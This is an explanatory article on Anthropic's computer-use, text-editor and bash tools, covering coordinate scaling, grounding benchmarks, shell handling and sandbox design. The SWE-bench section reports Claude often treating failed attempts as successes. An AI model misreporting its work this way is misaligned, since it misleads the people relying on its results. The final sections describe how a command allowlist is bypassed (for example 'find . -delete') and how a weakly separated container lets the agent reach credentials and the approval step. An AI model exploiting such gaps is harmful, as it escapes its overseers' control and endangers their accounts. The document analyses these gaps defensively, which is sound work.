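| `computer_20250124` (January 2025) | Added scroll, wait, hold_key, triple_click, left_mouse_down and left_mouse_up |
| `computer_20251124` (November 2025) | Added zoom, which gives a closer view of part of the screen and was off by default |
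| `computer_toolset_20260801` (August 2026) | Made each of the 17 actions a separate tool, switched zoom on by default, added a repeat count for keys and set rules for running several actions in a row |

The January 2025 additions closely match the gaps in the original list. Anthropic introduced this version for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reported that it made scrolling and cell selection more reliable, but published no figures for either. The model had also changed, so some of the gain may have come from better training.

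By September 2025, the sample code in Anthropic's documentation read a click's position from the click request, so a click no longer needed a separate mouse move first. The documentation describes this as a feature of every version, which contradicts the 2024 code. It also lists dragging and right, middle and double clicks as new in January 2025, although the 2024 schema already had all four.

In the current toolset, a click can include a coordinate. Without one, it lands at the pointer, as in 2024. A drag has a start point as well as an end point. The model can also hold a modifier key during a click, for example to select a range of cells by clicking the first and Shift-clicking the last. For drags that need a pause or a turn, it can press the mouse button, move the pointer in stages and release the button. A scroll takes a direction, a number of wheel clicks and an optional position, which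 would have suited the Fox Sports panel. The wait action can last up to 300 seconds.

Missing actions were evidently only part of the problem, since Anthropic still suggests Page Down for programs where the scroll action has no effect, and keyboard shortcuts for difficult dropdowns. It also warns that complex spreadsheet operations may take several attempts.

Anthropic's current documentation no longer lists the 2024 version, computer_20241022. In September 2025, it was still listed for the deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Chinese edition of the documentation, *计算机使用工具*, written when Claude Opus 4.6 was among the supported models, gave beta headers only for the two 2025 versions. Those two are also the only earlier versions in the current documentation.

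Other developers have kept much of the tool's design. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) documents a desktop tool whose description opens with the same sentence as Anthropic's from 2024. The newer tool reuses most of the action names and adds scrolling, waiting and triple clicks. Its schema still requires a coordinate only for moves and drags.

### How a batch runs

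Anthropic now calls a reply with several computer actions a batch action. In its example, the model makes three tool calls to click on a search box, type "pictures of cats" and take a screenshot.

The developer's program runs the three calls in order and sends the results back in one message. The click and the typing need only return "OK", and only the screenshot needs an image. With the 2024 tool, the same step required a move, a click and a type action. Even if the model requested all three in one reply, the reference implementation spent four seconds waiting and returned three images.

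Computer actions have to run one after another because they share a pointer, a keyboard and a screen, whereas a program can run some other tool calls, such as two weather lookups, at the same time. In the example, the click gives the search box keyboard focus, and typed text goes to whatever has focus. If the click failed and the program typed anyway, the text might end up in an open document or email.

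For this reason, Anthropic tells developers to stop a batch at the first failure. The program returns a normal result for each action that succeeded and an error message for the one that failed. For each remaining action, it must return a fixed sentence: "Not executed: an earlier computer action in this turn failed." The model can then use these results to make a new plan. If the program leaves any call unanswered, Anthropic's servers reject the next request. The 2025 sample code also processed every call in a reply, but it had no rule for skipping the rest after an error.

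A developer whose program can't handle batches can use a setting that limits the model to one action per reply.

The stopping rule covers only failures that the program can detect, such as a coordinate outside the screen or a failed screenshot. A click that misses the right button counts as a success, and the batch continues. The résumé error would also have passed, because the double click and the typing both ran without a detectable failure, even though the double click selected only the surname.

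Anthropic therefore recommends that developers who want the outcome checked every time prompt the model to end each batch with a screenshot. If a batch ends without one, the program can attach a screenshot to the last result, which saves a round trip. Either way, the model doesn't see the effect of a misplaced click until the rest of the batch has run.

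## How the model finds the right pixel

To click a button, the model has to turn a description such as "the Save button" into screen coordinates. Researchers call this skill grounding.

A model can understand a screenshot and still be poor at grounding. *UI-TARS* (2025), which introduced a rival agent, reports scores for both abilities. On ScreenQA-short, which asks about the contents of phone screens, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.1. On ScreenSpot, where a model has to point to an element on a phone, desktop or web screen, GPT-4o was right 18.3% of the time and Claude with computer use was right 83.0% of the time. Willison noted when computer use launched that earlier Claude models had also been poor at grounding.

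As a workaround, developers let GPT-4o decide what to click and had a second, smaller model find it on the screen. GPT-4o's ScreenSpot score rose to 81.4% when paired with UGround, a model trained to locate screen elements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher without a second model.

Grounding and reasoning still don't always improve together. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus was the stronger reasoner.

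### What "counting pixels" can mean

Anthropic wrote at launch that Claude counts how many pixels it has to move the cursor, and that training it to do so accurately "was critical". The company compared the difficulty to that of counting the A's in "banana", which language models often get wrong.

This shows that Anthropic trained the skill deliberately and that the model struggled to give mouse commands without it, but not how the model arrives at a number. Anthropic's description also doesn't quite match the tool. The mouse_move action takes a position measured from the corner of the screen, so the model doesn't need to work out a distance from the cursor.

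The model probably doesn't count individual pixels either. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude processes an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, each of which becomes one token. An image of 1,366 by 768 pixels has 49 columns and 28 rows of patches. A button centred at (1138, 640) is in the 41st column and the 23rd row, 18 pixels from the left edge of its patch. To give the right coordinates, the model has to identify the patch and place the button within it. The banana comparison fits this account, since models receive text as tokens, which can hide individual letters.

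The documentation describes the 2026 models. The 2024 model may have worked similarly, because its rule of one token per 750 pixels is close to the 784 pixels in a patch.

Anthropic has also tried printing a grid of coordinates over screenshots, but this did not reliably improve clicking. The grid should have helped if the model measured distances across the image as a person with a ruler would. The result suggests that the model has instead learned to associate places in an image with numbers, though the evidence is weak and comes from later models.

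The computer tool's description included an instruction to click "with the cursor tip in the center of the element". Aiming for the center leaves the most room for error. On a button 40 pixels wide and 20 high, the model can be almost 20 pixels off horizontally or 10 vertically and still hit it. Only the arrow's tip registers clicks, so a click misses if the tip is outside the button, even when the rest of the arrow overlaps it on the screenshot.

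### Why the size of the screenshot matters

Coordinates are only useful if the model and the developer's program use the same image size. In 2024 developers declared the size in two fields, display_width_px and display_height_px. The API inserted both numbers into the tool's description, so the model received the screen's resolution as text, separately from the screenshot.

Anthropic recommended screenshots no larger than 1,024 by 768 or 1,280 by 800 pixels. *Anthropic Computer Use Demo*, a copy of the company's instructions for the reference implementation posted by abhinavpola, warns that letting the API resize screenshots would make the model slower and less accurate. For screens smaller than 1,024 by 768, such as a phone's, it suggests adding black padding.

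The API shrinks an oversized image before the model receives it, and by default it doesn't notify the developer. For Anthropic's older models, the limits are 1,568 pixels on the longer side and about 1.15 million pixels in total. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot, which the API shrinks to 1,456 by 819.

Suppose a developer sends that screenshot unscaled and declares a screen of 1,920 by 1,080. A button at (1600, 900) on the real screen is at about (1213, 683) in the image the model receives. If the model returns those coordinates, the program clicks 387 pixels too far left and 217 pixels too high.

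The error grows with distance from the top-left corner. An icon at (35, 65) would appear at about (27, 49), and a click there might still hit it. A developer who tested only icons near that corner could miss the problem.

The model might correct for some of this, because the tool's description gives the declared size. Anthropic hasn't explained how much it corrects. But in 2026 Anthropic called this mismatch the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions, so any correction evidently wasn't enough.

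### Scaling a 1,920 by 1,080 screen

The reference implementation avoided the mismatch on common screens by shrinking each screenshot itself and storing the scale factor. The code, as copied on Glama, has three target sizes: 1,024 by 768, 1,280 by 800 and 1,366 by 768. It picks the first one that is narrower than the screen and has a width-to-height ratio within 0.02 of the screen's.

For a screen of 1,920 by 1,080, the ratio is 1.7778. The third target has a ratio of 1.7786, so it matches. (This target is slightly larger than Anthropic's own advice allowed, but within the API's limits.) The scaling factors are

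1,366 / 1,920 = 0.7115 horizontally and 768 / 1,080 = 0.7111 vertically.

The program shrinks the screenshot to 1,366 by 768 and declares that as the screen size. A button at (1600, 900) then appears at

(1,600 × 0.7115, 900 × 0.7111) ≈ (1138, 640).

If the model outputs (1138, 640), the program divides by the unrounded factors to get (1599.5, 900), then rounds to (1600, 900) and clicks in the right place.

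Each pixel of error in the model's answer becomes about 1.4 pixels on the screen. The program also can't reach every screen pixel, because the model has only 1,366 horizontal positions to choose from and the screen has 1,920. This doesn't affect clicks on an ordinary button, but a one-pixel line between two panels could fall between the available positions.

The code's check for impossible coordinates had a small flaw. It compared the model's answer with the size of the real screen instead of the smaller screenshot. If the model answered (1600, 900), a point outside the 1,366 by 768 screenshot, the program would accept it and scale it up to (2249, 1266), beyond the edge of the screen.

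### A screen the code did not handle

A wide monitor of 2,560 by 1,080 pixels has an aspect ratio of 2.37, which matches none of the three targets, so the program leaves the screenshot unchanged and declares the full size. Since 2,560 is over the limit of 1,568, the API shrinks the image by a factor of 0.6125, to about 1,568 by 662.

A button at (2000, 900) now appears at about (1225, 551). The program has no scaling factor to apply, because it did not shrink anything. If the model returns the button's position in the smaller image, the click lands 775 pixels too far left and 349 pixels too high.

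Ordinary monitors were affected too. The example screen in Anthropic's 2026 sample code, 1,512 by 982, wouldn't have matched any of the 2024 targets either.

The newer sample code doesn't have a list of targets. It calculates one factor from the API's limits and applies it to both dimensions:

factor = min(1, 1,568 / longer side, √(1,150,000 / total pixels)).

For the wide monitor this gives 0.6125, the same factor the API would have used. Because the program now has the factor, it can divide (1225, 551) by 0.6125 and click at about (2000, 900).

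### How often the 2024 model hit its target

ScreenSpot, where Claude scored 83.0%, is a fairly easy test. Its screenshots are cropped, and the average target covers 2.01% of the image. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test built from full screenshots of professional software. For each program, people who had used it for at least five years captured screens during their normal work, marked targets and wrote an instruction for each one. At least two annotators then reviewed each instruction.

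The result was 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications and three operating systems. Most of the screens were larger than 1,920 by 1,080, and some images spanned two monitors. A model passes if the point it gives is inside the marked box. The average target covers only 0.07% of the screenshot. In a 1,366 by 768 image, that equals a square 27 pixels wide, about the size of one of Claude's patches.

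Li and colleagues did not test Claude, but *UI-TARS* reports that Claude hit 17.1% of the 1,581 targets, or about 270. The table compares this score with those of other systems from the time and some newer ones.

| System | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.3% | 0.8% |
| UGround-7B | 73.3% | 16.5% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 82.5% | 18.9% |
| Claude computer use (2024) | 83.0% | 17.1% |
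| UI-TARS-72B (January 2025) | 88.4% | 38.1% |
| GUI-Spotlight (October 2025) | – | 52.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | – | 92.7% |

Claude was about as good as UGround and OS-Atlas, two small models built to locate items on a screen, and far ahead of GPT-4o. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Claude found 23.4% of the targets that had a text label and 7.1% of the icons. OS-Atlas did better on text, at 28.1%, and worse on icons, at 4.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that icons are hard because designers of professional programs expect users to know the icons already, and because many of them rarely appear in the web data used for training.

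Claude may have missed fewer clicks in normal use than the five in six it missed on this test, which uses small targets on large screens and allows only one answer. In the agent loop, the model could move the pointer, look at a new screenshot and correct its aim. The way testers prepared the screenshots may also have affected the score. A tester who sent Claude a large screenshot without scaling it would have run into the resizing problem, but it is unclear from the published score whether this happened.

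*UI-TARS* also reports that Claude's grounding accuracy was exactly 0.0% on two sets of Android tasks, and concludes that Claude's skill did not transfer well to phones. A mismatch in the format or scale of the coordinates seems a likelier explanation. Claude completed 27.9% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, which runs on a simulated phone, and it could hardly have done that without ever tapping the right place.

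The newest scores are much higher than Claude's 17.1%. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reached 52.8% with a fairly small model that was trained on only 18,500 examples and narrows its focus to part of the screen in several steps. MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, reports 92.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers still use Claude's score as a baseline, as *DRS-GUI* (2026) does.

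### Was the problem sight or search?

A model could miss a small button because the image is too coarse to show it clearly, or because the screen contains too many other things. Li and colleagues tested a remedy for both problems. They had the OS-Atlas model guess the target's location, cropped a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel area around the guess, and ran the model again on the crop. Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 40.2% without further training.

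The result depended on the size of the crop. A 512-pixel square scored 25.1%, because it often cut out useful context. The method also failed when the first guess was far from the target. When asked to find the button for deleting a file, the model first guessed a spot in the wrong window, and its second look covered only the area around that guess.

Li and colleagues got better results by having GPT-4o suggest where OS-Atlas should look. GPT-4o could draw on common layouts, such as a "new" button often being near a "delete" button. With these suggestions, OS-Atlas located 48.1% of the targets, though GPT-4o alone located only 0.8%. Much of the difficulty was evidently in choosing where to look, which a model can do without being able to give exact coordinates.

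Anthropic found no consistent benefit from a similar-sounding method, cutting a screenshot into tiles and sending them separately. The two results may be compatible, because tiles still leave the model with the whole screen to search, while cropping around a good guess removes most of it. The experiments also used different models, so comparing them can't establish why the results differ.

### Larger images

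From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, Anthropic's models accept more detailed images, up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 patches, or about 3.75 million pixels. The table compares these limits with the 2024 reference code.

| Screen | Image the model received in 2024 | Screen pixels per image pixel | Largest image under the newer limits | Screen pixels per image pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,920 × 1,080 | 1,366 × 768 | 1.4 | 1,920 × 1,080 | 1.0 |
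| 2,560 × 1,080 | about 1,568 × 662, shrunk by the API | 1.6 | 2,560 × 1,080 | 1.0 |
| 3,840 × 2,160 | 1,366 × 768 | 2.8 | 2,576 × 1,449 | 1.5 |

A full 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot takes 2,691 tokens, about twice as many as one of 1,366 by 768. When a long task puts more than 20 images in a request, Anthropic advises a stricter limit of 2,000 pixels per side, so the wide monitor's screenshots would then need shrinking.

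For Opus 4.7, Anthropic recommends starting at a resolution of 1,920 by 1,080. It reports a meaningful improvement over 1,280 by 720 but gives no figures. *UI-TARS* also found that larger images significantly improved its model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro.

### Zoom

Even the newer limits are too low for some screens. Anthropic gives the example of a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3,840 by 2,160 display. In a 1,280 by 720 screenshot, it is only about 5 pixels wide.

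The zoom action, introduced in November 2025, lets the model select a rectangle by two of its corners, and the developer's program captures that part of the screen at full resolution. The real screen is three times as wide and high as the small screenshot. If the model selects the area from (100, 200) to (400, 350) in the screenshot, the program can return an image of 900 by 450 pixels, in which the checkbox is its full 16 pixels wide.

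Anthropic's developer cookbook explains that without zooming, Claude sees an image once, at a fixed resolution, and no prompt can recover details too small to show up. A similar zoom tool more than doubled Claude's accuracy on a chart-reading test, though clicking involves a step that reading doesn't.

After zooming, the model still has to give its click in the coordinates of the full screenshot. If the checkbox is at (450, 225) in the enlarged image, its position in the screenshot is

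(100 + 450 / 3, 200 + 225 / 3) = (250, 275).

The program multiplies this by three and clicks at (750, 825). Zoom helps the model recognize the checkbox, but the click target is still only 5 pixels wide. For very small targets, Anthropic also suggests using the keyboard or enlarging the page itself, which makes the target bigger on the screen as well as in the image.

### One set of coordinates

The August 2026 version of the tool no longer accepts display_width_px or display_height_px. All coordinates refer to the screenshot that the program returned, so a developer can't declare the wrong size. The API also no longer shrinks these screenshots. If one is too large, the request fails with an error before the model clicks anything.

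The program still has to convert the model's coordinates into a position on the real screen, and it can get this wrong. On a Mac with a Retina display, for instance, a screenshot has twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system used for clicks. If the program sends the model a full-size screenshot, it has to halve the model's coordinates before clicking.

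## The text-editor tool and the bash tool

Claude uses the text-editor tool by naming a file and the change it wants, and the bash tool by writing a command. Both tools return their results as text, and neither needs the coordinates or screenshots that the computer tool relies on.

### Five editing commands

The text-editor tool was named `str_replace_editor`. The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Text editor tool* lists the five commands the tool had at its release in October 2024. In every call, the model gives a command and a file path.

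| Command | Other inputs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| view | `view_range` (optional), the first and last line to show | Returns the text of a file, or lists the contents of a folder |
| create | `file_text` | Makes a new file with that text |
| str_replace | `old_str`, `new_str` | Replaces one piece of text with another |
| insert | `insert_line`, `new_str` | Adds text after the given line, or at the start of the file if the line is 0 |
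| undo_edit | none | Reverses the last edit to the file |

In Anthropic's example, the program adds a number to each line it returns for `view`, so the model can view a range of lines or insert text at a particular line. The numbers aren't in the file, so the model has to leave them out of `old_str`.

Whoever writes the program decides some details of how the commands work. In one developer's version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and code, `create` returns an error instead of overwriting an existing file. Viewing a folder lists its contents two levels deep, without hidden files, and the program cuts off very long results and marks the cut.

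The `undo_edit` command requires the program to keep old copies of files. If the program saves a copy only when the editor changes a file, `undo_edit` can also erase changes made by shell commands. Suppose Claude edits a file with the editor, changes it again with a shell command, and then calls `undo_edit`. The program would restore the copy from before the first edit, erasing both changes.

### Why the old text must occur exactly once

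Suppose a file called prices.py has four lines:

```python
price = 10
print(price)
price = 20
print(price)
```

The user wants the last line to print the price with 20% tax. If Claude calls `str_replace` with `print(price)` as the old text, the program finds it on lines 2 and 4. Replacing either the first match or both would change line 2, which the user wants to keep, so the program changes nothing and returns an error. The developer chooses the wording, but the 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Text editor tool* suggests reporting the number of matches and asking for more context.

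Claude can then include the line above, which makes the old text unique:

```json
{
  "command": "str_replace",
  "path": "/tmp/prices.py",
  "old_str": "price = 20\nprint(price)",
  "new_str": "price = 20\nprint(price * 1.2)"
}
```

The `\n` stands for a line break.

Claude also gets an error if the old text doesn't occur at all. The match has to be exact, including spaces and indentation, so `print( price )` would fail. This helps because a failed match often means that the model has reproduced the text incorrectly or the file has changed since the model viewed it. An instruction to replace line 4 would have no such check. If someone had added a line at the top of prices.py, line 4 would now be `price = 20`, and the program would overwrite it without reporting an error. The `insert` command uses line numbers, so it also lacks this check.

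A unique match can still produce a bad edit. In Anthropic's example, Claude fixes a Python error by adding a missing colon to the end of `for num in range(2, limit + 1)`. If Claude repeated the call by mistake, the old text would still match exactly once, because the corrected line still contains it, and the edit would add a second colon.

### Where the editing method came from

In an engineering post about a coding test of the new model, Anthropic wrote that it had tried several ways for a model to specify changes to a file and chose string replacement because it was the most reliable. Anthropic gave no figures and did not describe the alternatives.

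String replacement also lets the model change one line of a 1,000-line file by writing a few lines instead of all 1,000. When Anthropic released the editor as a separate tool, Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic API* that the company had been using the same technique in Claude Artifacts, which lets people build documents and small apps in a chat, and in Claude Code, its programming agent.

Anthropic built the agent for its coding test on SWE-agent, an open-source framework that Princeton University researchers had released earlier in 2024. The researchers argued that language models need commands designed for them, much as human programmers need good editors. SWE-agent's edit command replaced a numbered range of lines. Anthropic kept the general idea but changed how the model specifies an edit.

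Anthropic likewise wrote that "much more attention should go into designing tool interfaces for models", and said that it had tested its tools on many kinds of task to find out how a model might misunderstand them. Models sometimes made mistakes with relative paths, which give a file's location starting from the current folder, after the agent had moved to another folder. Anthropic therefore made the tool require absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system and don't depend on the current folder.

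Anthropic's documentation is less strict about paths. In its example for the provider-defined editor, Claude's view command uses a relative path, `primes.py`. Whether that path works depends on the developer's program and the folder it runs in.

### A shell that stays open

Bash is the standard command shell on most Linux systems. A call to the bash tool contains either a `command` to run or a request to `restart` the shell. Durner noticed that the reference implementation kept a single shell process running between calls. If Claude ran `cd /tmp`, its next command would run in the folder /tmp, and any variables it had set in the shell would persist.

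A program can easily detect when a shell has closed, but detecting when a command has finished is harder if the shell stays open. The sample code in Anthropic's *Bash tool* (2026) solves this by making the shell print a marker after each command. The program reads until it reaches the marker, then returns the output that came before it.

A bash tool on Glama, which another developer seems to have adapted from Anthropic's code, works similarly and always uses the marker `<<exit>>`. If a command prints that text, for example by displaying the tool's source code, the tool could stop reading the output too soon. Anthropic's 2026 sample avoids this by generating a new random marker for each command.

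Some commands never finish, often because they are waiting for typed input. The marker then never appears, so the program needs a time limit. The limit is 120 seconds in the version on Glama and 30 seconds in Anthropic's 2026 example. When the time runs out, Anthropic's example kills the shell and everything the command started, opens a new shell and reports the timeout to Claude. Claude can also request a restart. Files on disk survive a restart, but the current folder, variables and running programs do not.

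Error messages come back in the same text as ordinary output, in the order they appeared. If Claude misspells a command, it gets the shell's usual "command not found" and can try again. Anthropic advises developers to mark failed calls with the `is_error` field, but its sample code for running commands doesn't do this. The code also doesn't return the exit status, the number that shows whether a Linux command succeeded. If a command prints nothing, Claude therefore can't tell from the result whether it worked.

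Very long output uses up the model's context window. In the reference implementation's system prompt, Anthropic told Claude to send such output to a temporary file, then search the file with the `grep` command or read it with the text-editor tool. The 2026 documentation suggests that the developer's program should also cut off long output, for instance after 100 lines.

### Checking a command before it runs

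A shell command is text, so a program can check it more easily than it can check a click. Anthropic's 2026 sample accepts nine commands, mostly for reading and searching files, and rejects symbols that chain commands or redirect their output.

The check is easy to get past. Anthropic points out that it misses a chaining symbol with no spaces around it, as in `cat data.txt|grep x`. The list of approved commands has a bigger gap because it includes `find`, which normally searches for files. The sample check would allow `find . -delete`, which deletes everything in the current folder. Anthropic describes the check as a way to catch obvious mistakes and tells developers to rely on isolating the whole shell.

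### The bash tool and a terminal window

With the bash tool, Claude can list the files in a folder by sending `ls` in one call and getting the names as text. It could also do this with the computer tool, but it would have to open a terminal window on the desktop, type `ls`, press Return and read the names from a screenshot, and a long list would scroll out of view. The text uses far fewer tokens than an image and stays in the conversation after the reference implementation removes old screenshots.

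A terminal window is better than the bash tool for programs that need input while they run. According to Anthropic, the bash tool can't handle password prompts or full-screen text programs such as the editor vim. In a terminal window, Claude can read the prompt in a screenshot and type a response.

The terminal window runs a separate shell from the bash tool. The two shells have the same files, but each has its own variables and current folder, so changing folder with the bash tool doesn't change it in the terminal window.

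### Three tools on one machine

The reference implementation ran all three tools inside one container, so each could use what the others produced. Suppose a user asks Claude to make a web page and check how it looks. Claude could do it in these steps:

1. Create `/tmp/page.html` with the text-editor tool.
2. Open the page in Firefox by running `(DISPLAY=:1 firefox-esr /tmp/page.html &)` with the bash tool.
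3. Take a screenshot with the computer tool.
4. Fix a misspelled heading with `str_replace`.
5. Press F5 with the computer tool to reload the page, and check the new screenshot.

The command in step 2 follows a pattern from Anthropic's system prompt. Linux can run several displays at once, and `DISPLAY=:1` opens Firefox on the one the computer tool captures. The `&` runs Firefox in the background. Without it, the shell would wait for Firefox to close, and the call would probably reach its time limit. Since the window might take a while to appear, Anthropic told Claude to take a screenshot to confirm that it had opened.

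Anthropic's 2026 documentation says the bash tool can't run graphical programs, which seems to contradict the 2024 instructions. The newer page probably covers the bash tool without a desktop attached. A shell can start a graphical program if a display is available, but the tool's text output doesn't show the program's window.

The tools' design doesn't require them to run on the same machine. A developer could run shell commands in one container and show Claude the desktop of another. Claude then couldn't find on the screen a file it had created through the shell.

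If a document is open in a desktop program and Claude changes the file with the text-editor tool, the program may still show the old version, and saving from it could overwrite Claude's change.

Anthropic used the system prompt to encourage Claude to switch between tools. If Claude had taken one screenshot of a PDF and needed to read all of it, it was supposed to find the document's web address, download the file, convert it to plain text with pdftotext, and open the result in the text-editor tool. Claude could then read a few text results instead of a screenshot of every page, but it would miss charts and anything else that existed only as an image.

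In the copy of the prompt that Durner reprinted, Anthropic gave similar advice for web pages with a lot of text. It told Claude to look at the page on the screen first, then download the page's code and read that. This works for public pages whose text is in the downloaded code, but pages that require a login are harder because a separate download doesn't normally use the browser's login. The copy in PromptHub's *Anthropic* doesn't include this advice, so the two copies probably come from different revisions.

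### Contradictory instructions about the terminal

In the computer tool's description, Anthropic told Claude, "You do not have access to a terminal or applications menu." But the bash tool gave Claude a shell, and Anthropic explained in the system prompt how to use it. The prompt's example of starting a graphical program was `(DISPLAY=:1 xterm &)`, which opens a terminal window.

The two instructions make more sense if the description applies only to the computer tool. The sentence was accurate if a developer supplied only that tool, as Anthropic allowed, and a desktop with no terminal icon. Adding the bash tool made the sentence misleading, and the developer couldn't delete it.

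The prompt also used two names for the editor. In one place, Anthropic called it `str_replace_editor`, the exact name the model had to use in a tool call. In others, it wrote `StrReplaceEditTool`, which was not the name of any tool in the request. That is an odd mistake in a prompt for a tool-using model, though Claude could probably work out what the name meant.

Claude still ran commands in the first day's tests despite the contradiction. The contradiction may have made Claude use the shell less often than it should have, but Anthropic published no comparison with a corrected description.

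### What early users did with the shell

On launch day, Willison had Claude compile and run a small C program that prints a greeting. The container already had gcc, a compiler, which turns the code a programmer writes into a program the computer can run. Claude then did the same with a program for the Mandelbrot set, a fractal.

He also had Claude install ffmpeg, a program for converting audio and video, which the container didn't have. Claude could add missing Ubuntu software with the command `apt-get install`, as long as the machine had internet access and Claude had permission to install it.

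Willison's list is informal, and he didn't report how many attempts each task took or which tool calls Claude made. In the one failure he reported, Claude tried to solve a Sudoku puzzle on the screen and filled several squares with invalid numbers. It had the tools to write and run a short program that could have solved the puzzle. A model may not use a suitable tool even when it has one, which matters for the wider argument about whether agents should click or write code.

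### A coding test without a screen

Anthropic tested the upgraded model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that people had confirmed were solvable. The problems come from bug reports and requests in open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code from just before a programmer resolved the issue, and has to change the code to resolve it. The benchmark then runs tests that came with the programmer's solution and that the model can't see.

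The agent had a prompt, a bash tool and an editing tool that used the string-replacement rule, but no screen. Anthropic kept the surrounding program simple and let the model choose the steps. The run continued until the model ended it or reached its limit of 200,000 tokens.

The table gives the results that Anthropic reported, with the percentages converted into numbers of problems.

| Model | Score | Problems solved, out of 500 |
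|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 49.0% | 245 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40.6% | 203 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 33.4% | 167 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.2% | 111 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2% | 36 |

The previous best score on the benchmark's public leaderboard was 45.2%, or 226 problems. The upgraded Sonnet solved 19 more problems than that, and 78 more than its predecessor.

Anthropic ran its models with the same tools, so the tools alone can't explain the gain over the June model. The new model was better at using them. Anthropic found that the new model corrected itself more often and tried different solutions instead of repeating the same mistake. It may also have had more training with this kind of editor, but Anthropic didn't say whether the older models had trained on it.

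The result is also weak evidence of the model's ability to use a graphical interface, since Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic planned to launch without image input, beat the June version of Sonnet.

Anthropic described one typical run. Claude looked through the project's files with the editing tool, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, and ran it with the bash tool. It then edited the project's code and ran the script again to check the fix. The run took 12 steps, but many successful runs took hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens, and some attempts filled the context window before the model finished.

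Claude often treated a failed attempt as a success. Sometimes it had patched over a fault that needed a deeper repair. In other cases its solution worked but failed the hidden tests, and Anthropic thought these failures were a little unfair. Anthropic also found failures caused by the test setup rather than the model, such as the system installing the same change twice.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could interpret images, but Anthropic hadn't given the agent a way to open image files. Anthropic reported that this made some problems especially hard to debug and made the model more likely to invent things. For example, a bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, may be obvious from the chart but hard to find in the code. In the computer-use container, Claude could have opened the chart on the desktop and taken a screenshot.

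### What has changed since 2024

Anthropic released the text-editor tool separately from computer use in March 2025, with the same five commands. In April 2025 it removed `undo_edit` and renamed the tool `str_replace_based_edit_tool` for the Claude 4 models. The current version, from July 2025, lets developers limit how many characters of a file Claude receives at once.

Anthropic didn't explain why it removed `undo_edit`. Claude can still reverse an edit by swapping the old and new text in another `str_replace` call. Anthropic also advises developers to back up files before Claude edits them, but its sample backup code keeps only one copy of each file and overwrites it with each new backup, so the original is lost after two edits.

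The text for an `insert` command has also moved from the `new_str` field to `insert_text`. This change isn't in Anthropic's change log, and a program that reads only the old field would fail to insert anything.

The bash tool has changed less. The current version, `bash_20250124`, still takes a command or a restart request, and it no longer needs a beta header. The 2024 version worked only with the October 2024 model, which Anthropic has retired.

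In its 2026 documentation for computer use, Anthropic says that Claude typically uses the text-editor and bash tools alongside the computer tool, and the first example still includes all three.

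## The sandboxed Ubuntu desktop and the risks it left

Developers had to supply the computer that Claude operated. But the reference implementation provided a Linux desktop that they could start with one command in Docker, a program for running containers. They could also build their own environment, as Hu, Ouyang and colleagues did when they tried the model on Windows and macOS.

### From Linux to the chat page

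The container ran Ubuntu 22.04, a version of Linux. It had no monitor, so it used Xvfb, a virtual display that keeps the screen image in memory. The computer tool took screenshots by copying this image, and used xdotool to send clicks and keystrokes to the programs on the display.

A bare display has no title bars and nothing to decide which window is in front, so the desktop used a window manager, Mutter, to handle both. A small program called tint2 drew a panel, the strip of icons and open windows that most desktops have along one edge. The desktop also had programs for Claude to use, which Anthropic lists as Firefox, the LibreOffice office suite, text editors and file managers.

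The container let a person watch Claude work without installing anything else. It included noVNC, which shows a remote desktop in a browser, and a chat page written with Streamlit, a Python library for simple web apps. A single local web page showed Claude's messages and screenshots on the left and the live desktop on the right. On the first day, Willison asked Claude to go to his website and search for pelicans, and it worked on the first attempt.

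Anthropic could have offered a narrower environment than a full desktop. Durner compared the container with his own project, Aileen, which had only a browser and worked under very tight restrictions. The full desktop let Claude move between a browser, a spreadsheet and a shell, but it also gave Claude more ways to do damage.

### What the container protected

The container kept Claude off the developer's own desktop. Claude's clicks went to the virtual display, and its shell commands acted on the container's files. On a Mac like Willison's, Docker runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, which adds another layer between Claude and the user's files.

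The container did much less to protect the outside world. Anthropic told Claude in the system prompt that it had internet access and was free to install software. The launch command did not limit which sites Claude could visit. Forms and emails that Claude sent had the same real effects as those sent by a person.

Installing Ubuntu software normally takes administrator rights, so Claude evidently had them inside the container. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice to use a machine "with minimal privileges", although administrator rights inside a container give less control than the same rights on the computer that runs it.

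The launch command also opened four network ports for the chat page and the desktop view. By default, Docker makes these ports reachable from other computers on the network. On a shared office network without a firewall, a colleague could have opened the chat page and given Claude a task.

### "Weakly separated"

Anthropic described the parts of its demo as "weakly separated" in the instructions that abhinavpola copied. The agent loop ran inside the container that Claude controlled, so Claude could reach the developer's credentials and any approval step.

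The launch command passed the developer's API key into the container, and the demo saved the key with other settings in a folder there. Anyone who obtained the key could send requests to Claude at the developer's expense. Anthropic suggested that developers using Amazon Bedrock share with the container the whole folder where AWS keeps their credentials. Depending on the account's permissions, someone who obtained those credentials might also be able to open a company's databases or start new servers. On the same page, Anthropic warned developers not to give the model access to login information.

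Developers took little risk by trying the demo for an afternoon with a new API key, but much more if they ran the suggested command with a work account.

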